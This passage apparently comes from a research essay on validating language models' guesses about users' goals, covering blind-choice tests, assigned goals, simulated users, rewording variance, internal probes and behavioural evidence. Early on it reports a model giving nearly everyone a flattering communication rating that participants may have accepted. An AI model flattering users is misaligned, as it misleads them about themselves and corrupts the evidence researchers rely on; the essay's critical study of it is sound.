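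Shang and colleagues see many of these changes as people correcting a biased view of themselves. One participant had reported rarely making others laugh, then saw examples of doing so. This correction is convincing because other people's laughter is on record. Other changes are harder to interpret. On a five-point scale of how structured their communication was, the model rated people an average of 1.39 points higher than they rated themselves. The average size of the disagreement, ignoring direction, was also 1.39, so the model must have rated practically everyone higher than they rated themselves. After seeing examples of their structured messages, one participant decided they had been "a little harsh" on themselves. They may have been, or they may have accepted a flattering rating that the model gave nearly everyone.

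If researchers had asked only for endorsement, they would have counted all of these revised opinions as agreement from the start.

### A blind choice between guesses

A stronger test would take the user's report first and then ask the user to pick out the model's guess about them from its guesses about other people. The tenant would report why she wanted a politer letter, then read four guesses in random order, one about her and one about each of three other users with similar requests. She would choose the one that fit her best without knowing which was about her. Someone choosing at random would be right 25% of the time.

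This test handles flattery and vagueness particularly well if researchers put users in groups of four and show everyone in a group the same four guesses. Suppose one guess says that the user is being more considerate than the other person deserves, and all four users choose it. Only one of them is right, so the group scores 25%, the same as chance, and the guess's broad appeal doesn't raise the score. A user's tendency to agree doesn't matter either, because each user can choose only one guess.

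If some users recognise their own guess and the rest choose at random, then

share who recognise their guess = (share correct − .25) / .75

If 40 of 100 users choose correctly, about 20% recognised the guess about them. With 100 users, 34 or more would choose correctly by luck only about 3% of the time, so even a modest success would be detectable. Detecting a smaller share of recognised guesses would take a larger study.

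The nearest existing test seems to be the second half of Shang and colleagues' study. The employees read three unlabelled replies to each of ten workplace scenarios and ranked the replies by how well each matched the way they would communicate. They ranked the reply based on the model's profile of them first 42.5% of the time, the generic reply 32.5% and the reply based on their self-ratings 25.0%, where chance would be 33.3%. The profile had an advantage over the self-ratings because it came with examples of the employee's behaviour. None of the replies used a colleague's profile, so replies based on a profile that suited most people in the organisation could also have come first most often.

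As with the mismatched-user baseline, the other guesses should come from people with similar requests. Otherwise, the tenant will recognise hers because it mentions a landlord. The researcher should also remove details that reveal whose conversation each guess came from. If one letter was to a landlord and another to a neighbour, for example, both guesses could say "the recipient". The edits must keep the motive, and someone who hasn't seen the users' reports should check the edited guesses.

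Taking the report first lets the researcher distinguish guesses that match the report from guesses that may capture something it left out. If the tenant reports that she wants her deposit and picks the guess that says so, her choice adds little to the ordinary score, since she may just be looking for what she wrote. But if the model's guess about her is the one about embarrassment and she picks it over the others, the model may have found something her report left out. It would be good evidence that the model finds such things if users often chose correctly even when the guess had scored badly against their reports. Some users may pass over a guess they would otherwise have recognised because it differs from what they wrote, so it would be worth letting a random half choose before they report.

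The tenant might choose correctly even if she thinks all four guesses are wrong, by picking the closest one. Asking her to rate all four before she chooses would show this, though the ratings would have the usual weaknesses. Like the mismatched-user baseline, the test also gives a model no credit for a correct guess that is equally true of the other users.

The test also cannot correct for the limits of people's self-knowledge. If a suggestion on the screen prompted the tenant's request without her realising, she will reject the guess that it did. And if the model correctly guesses that she is hiding a cat from her landlord, she may recognise that the guess is right and still choose another one.

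## Checks that do not rest on the user's word

Users' reports and endorsements cannot reveal influences that the users never noticed, such as the suggestion on our tenant's screen. To detect those, a researcher needs a criterion that does not depend on what users say. Several exist, and each requires an assumption.

### Giving people a goal

A researcher can assign participants a goal instead of asking them what they want. A participant might get a card saying that she is a tenant who needs her deposit back, and the researcher would compare the model's guess about her goal with the card.

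Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) ran a similar test in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, using 500 planning problems of five kinds, such as stacking blocks. In each problem, an imaginary person had two to six goals, and the researchers hid at least one from the model. The person might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4 and the robot holding block 2, but mention only the first. The model also saw the person's plan and a description of the person's mistaken beliefs about the situation. If the plan has the robot picking up block 3, the person may want that block moved.

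Scoring is easy because a goal is either on the list or not. The table shows how often two models named every hidden goal without adding any false ones.

| Problem | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Childsnack | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Driverlog | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
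| Satellite | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

Neither model asked anything until Sikes and Sreedharan told it to. Asking helped Gemma, especially with blocks, but did little for Qwen. The share of Qwen's answers that included goals the person didn't have rose from 11% to 36%.

A version of DeepSeek, another language model, played the person and answered the models' questions. Its answers often listed the goals outright, which left little to infer, and were sometimes false. The gains from asking questions therefore depend partly on how this simulated person behaved.

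Simulated users are popular because testing with people is slow and expensive. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people on tasks from τ-bench, which tests AI assistants on customer service. A language model usually plays the customer and gets instructions such as to return an order. The test then checks whether the shop's database ends up in the right state. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the same assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

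For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues picked 18 tasks on which the assistant had succeeded half the time, on average, with simulated customers. Its overall success rate with American participants was close, at 45.2%, but the rates differed more on some tasks. Where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

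Part of the first gap arises because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five runs of each, and a task that succeeds one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time. This can't explain the second gap, since the average task succeeded about 68% of the time and fresh simulated runs would probably have come out above 60%. The difference between simulated and human success rates also depended on who the people were. Averaged over the difficulty levels, it was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

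In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that most of the general-purpose simulators made the assistant's job too easy. The assistant succeeded with 63.6% of people and with up to 77.8% of simulated customers. Only 1.0% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer were short, compared with 29.0% of the messages people wrote. Simulated customers also tended to give their details at the start, while a person might say only that they needed help with a return. Giving so much away early is a serious flaw in a test of user modelling, because the model is supposed to infer what users leave out. Telling one simulator to behave more like the participants made some features of its behaviour closer to theirs but made it less like them overall.

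Real participants pose a different problem because they can misunderstand instructions or carry out only part of them. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. If a participant misreads her card, a model that correctly guesses what she is trying to do will lose points. Researchers can reduce this risk by having participants restate the goal before they start. This again relies on their word, but only about something they have just read.

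Assigned goals are useful for studying motives that people would normally hide. A researcher could tell a participant to keep a cat secret from her landlord and see whether the model infers that motive. But an assigned goal is clear from the start and doesn't change, so researchers can't use it to test how a model responds to users who haven't decided what they want. They also can't assign someone a motive she is unaware of.

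### Rewording the request

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, propose a test that needs no answer key. They reason that a model that understands a request should give the same answers however the user words it, and different answers when the user wants something else. They divide the variance of a model's answers into three parts:

Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

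Here v is the answer, I is the user's intent, p is the exact prompt, and E[v | p] is the average answer to that prompt. The first part comes from differences in intent, the second from differences in phrasing, and the third from differences among the model's answers to the same prompt. Dividing each part by the total gives three shares that add up to 1.

Suppose a model estimates how many boxes someone needs to move house. For a small flat, its answers average 30 boxes with one wording and 50 with another. For a family house, they average 90 and 110. Answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 20. The averages for flat and house are 40 and 100, each 30 away from the overall average of 70, so intent contributes 30² = 900 to the variance. Each wording's average is 10 away from the average for its intent, so phrasing contributes 10² = 100. Variation between answers to the same prompt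 contributes 20² = 400. Of the total variance of 1,400, intent therefore accounts for 64%, phrasing for 7% and variation within prompts for 29%.

Kunievsky and Evans used 24 estimation questions on subjects such as travel, personal finance and health. They made 12 versions of each by changing a detail, such as a person's income, and reworded the prompts by translating them through several languages and back into English. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in the answers of Llama 3B and 8B, and about 50% for Llama 70B and Gemma 12B and 27B. Most of the variation in the two smallest models' answers was unrelated to the prompt. The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing, and Gemma 12B did almost as well as Llama 70B.

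A model can do well on this test even if all its answers are wrong. Kunievsky and Evans give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020, which might answer questions about 2023 consistently but incorrectly. They accept this because they want to measure whether the model has understood the question. But the shares don't fully establish that either. In the moving example, the shares would stay the same if the model swapped its answers for the house and the flat.

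The test also depends on the researcher knowing which changes of wording leave the intent unchanged. Human checkers found that the translated prompts mostly kept their meaning, and a model should clearly answer a question about 300 miles differently from one about 100. Our tenant's prompts are harder to judge. "Make this a bit nicer" and "make this polite but firm" could be the same request, or the second could be a sign that she cares about the deposit. A model that treats them alike will look more consistent, but it may miss the best clue to her purpose.

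### What a model encodes and what it does

A model might also work out what a user wants and then ignore it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for this inside six models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Kwon used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a message.

In the main experiment, the sender shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The two versions of the message differ only in their opening, where one sender expresses pride in the thing, for example, and another asks the model to be blunt. The probe used the model's internal state just before the reply, and Kwon tested it on wordings that weren't in its training data. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about .50.

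| What the sender wants | How the message conveys it | Probe | Classifier using only the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or criticism | Stated in the opening | 1.00 | .46–.48 |
| Recognition or criticism | An explicit request in both versions | .90–1.00 | .69 |
| Recognition or criticism | Implied by the context | .87–.95 | .65 |
| Support or practical help | Implied by the context | .71–.86 | .57 |

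The last column shows that the probe was doing more than detecting particular words. Kwon also trained probes on shuffled labels, and the best of these reached only .61 on the smallest model. In the first version, only senders who wanted criticism asked for anything, so the probe might merely have detected whether there was a request. The second row addresses this possibility.

The contexts that implied the sender's wish also differed in warmth. A birthday present for one's mother suggests a wish for recognition, and a portfolio entry a wish for criticism. Kwon therefore trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. The probe scored .63 on one model and .83 on another, so the models seem to encode the sender's wish separately from warmth, though warmth or other features of the context may have helped the probe.

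Three of the six models often failed to act on what they had encoded. When the sender wanted recognition, these three refrained from offering feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 82% to 93% for the other three. Kwon then tried steering, adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal state as it writes. This raised the first three models' rates to between 85% and 98%.

Steering failed in other cases. The most obvious pattern to add, the average difference between the two kinds of message at the layer where the probe did best, didn't improve the replies, so Kwon had to search for a different pattern and layer. For support versus practical help, random patterns changed the replies as much as the learned one did. The successful pattern also made replies worse for senders who had asked for criticism, because it suppressed that criticism. In two models, the share of these senders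 who got feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12%. Kwon argues that the pattern still represents the sender's wish and doesn't control feedback in general, since it is nearly unrelated to the pattern that distinguishes replies with feedback from those without.

Instructions also gave mixed results. Explicitly telling the smallest model what the sender wanted worked about as well as steering. But when Kwon told it only to "consider what this person is looking for", the rate at which it refrained from offering feedback fell from 65% to 45%.

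A model can identify a user's goal and still fail to serve it. For example, it could correctly guess that a tenant wants her deposit back, yet write a letter that drops the demand. A model can also serve a goal it has not identified, as when one that congratulates everybody suits users who want recognition. Researchers who want to know whether better guesses make better assistants therefore have to measure the replies as well.

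A probe still needs a criterion for what each user wants. Kwon wrote the messages and decided what each sender wanted, but a real person who mentions a portfolio may be hoping for praise. The obvious source of labels for real users is their own reports, which may contain errors.

### What users do next

Users reveal something about their goals by what they do. If the model softens a sentence about the deposit and the tenant changes it back, she probably cares about the deposit, whatever she says. Jin and colleagues' next-message experiment suggested that many users' reports fit what they did next.

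Behaviour can also mislead. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary smart pantry that learns what to buy from what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so has always kept only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that the Doritos disappear and orders bigger bags. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat but fails at its purpose, which is to learn what the owner wants.

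Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem, because the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to the state of mind behind it. They compare it to sonar, where the time an echo takes to return gives a distance only if one knows how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Similarly, one can infer a preference from behaviour only with a theory of how people come to act. Recording more meals would make the pantry better at predicting meals, but it would not separate what the owner wants from what the owner can't resist.

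Chatbot users may also act in ways that don't show what they want. The tenant may accept the first draft out of habit, or because the letter has to go out today. Zhao and colleagues mention students who have ChatGPT do their homework although they want to learn the subject. A model that guessed that such a student wants to learn would look wrong if the researcher judged the guess by what the student did.

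Kleinberg et al. also describe a study of Facebook in which users' behaviour and reports conflicted. Facebook's feed, which learns from users' clicks, ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers allowed for how interested the user was in the posts. When asked, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. They may have been reluctant to admit a preference for their own group. But Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, showed no such bias, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These findings make it more likely that the feed learned from hasty clicks that users wouldn't endorse on reflection.

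This suggests giving more weight to actions that take some thought. Clicking on an article is nearly automatic, but reading it to the end or commenting on it is less so. With a chatbot, spending ten minutes editing a draft is better evidence than pasting it straight into an email. Where quick and slow actions conflict, the quick ones are probably a poor guide to what the user wants. Kleinberg et al. also recommend surveying a small sample of users to learn how behaviour relates to what people want, so the behavioural check still depends partly on users' word.

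Behaviour is most useful when users can't tell whether a suggestion influenced them. A researcher could show the suggestion "Make this more polite" to a random half of users. If 12% of those who see it ask for a politer letter, compared with 8% of the others, the suggestion caused at least a third of the requests in the first group. The comparison wouldn't identify which users the suggestion influenced. But if hardly anyone in the first group mentions it, their reports must be leaving out a cause, and the guesses of a model that matches all of those reports must leave it out too.

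### Whether the task succeeded

A researcher might instead judge a guess by whether the user achieved their goal, but success also depends on skill and luck. For example, a tenant may get her deposit back because the landlord would have paid anyway.

It isn't always clear what counts as success, either. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures and about 67% of those it had marked as successes, so τ-bench's results barely predicted their judgments. Participants may overlook a mistake in the order, while τ-bench accepts only one final state of the database, even when another would have satisfied the customer. Later audits also found faults in some of its tasks.

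### What other people say

Vazire's comparison of self and others suggests that the tenant's sister could help check a guess about a lasting motive, such as a tendency to avoid conflict. This assumes that she has seen the tenant in similar situations, isn't flattering the tenant, and has formed her own opinion. If she knows about the letter only from the tenant's explanation, she will repeat any mistake in it.

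### When imperfect checks agree

None of these checks is good enough to replace the user's report, but several weak ones can together support a conclusion. Suppose two checks each answer a yes-or-no question about users correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 0.64 / 0.68 = 94% of the time.

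Now suppose the two checks tend to fail on the same users, so that both are wrong in 15% of cases and both are right in 75%. Each is still right 80% of the time, but when they agree, they are right only 83% of the time. The second check adds almost nothing, even though the two now agree in 90% of cases, up from 68% before. High agreement can be a sign that two checks make the same mistakes.

The tenant's report and her endorsement of a guess can share the same errors, since both depend on what she knows about herself. A probe trained on users' reports would share the errors in those reports too. Language models that simulate users may resemble one another, and Zhou and colleagues warn that agreement among several simulators can't replace a check with people.

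Reports and behaviour are a better pair because what distorts one needn't distort the other. If the tenant is wrong about why she asked for politeness, that needn't affect which sentences she later puts back. Being in a hurry to send the letter may affect her edits without distorting what she writes in a private note. The two aren't fully independent, though, because writing the note may give her the idea for the edit.
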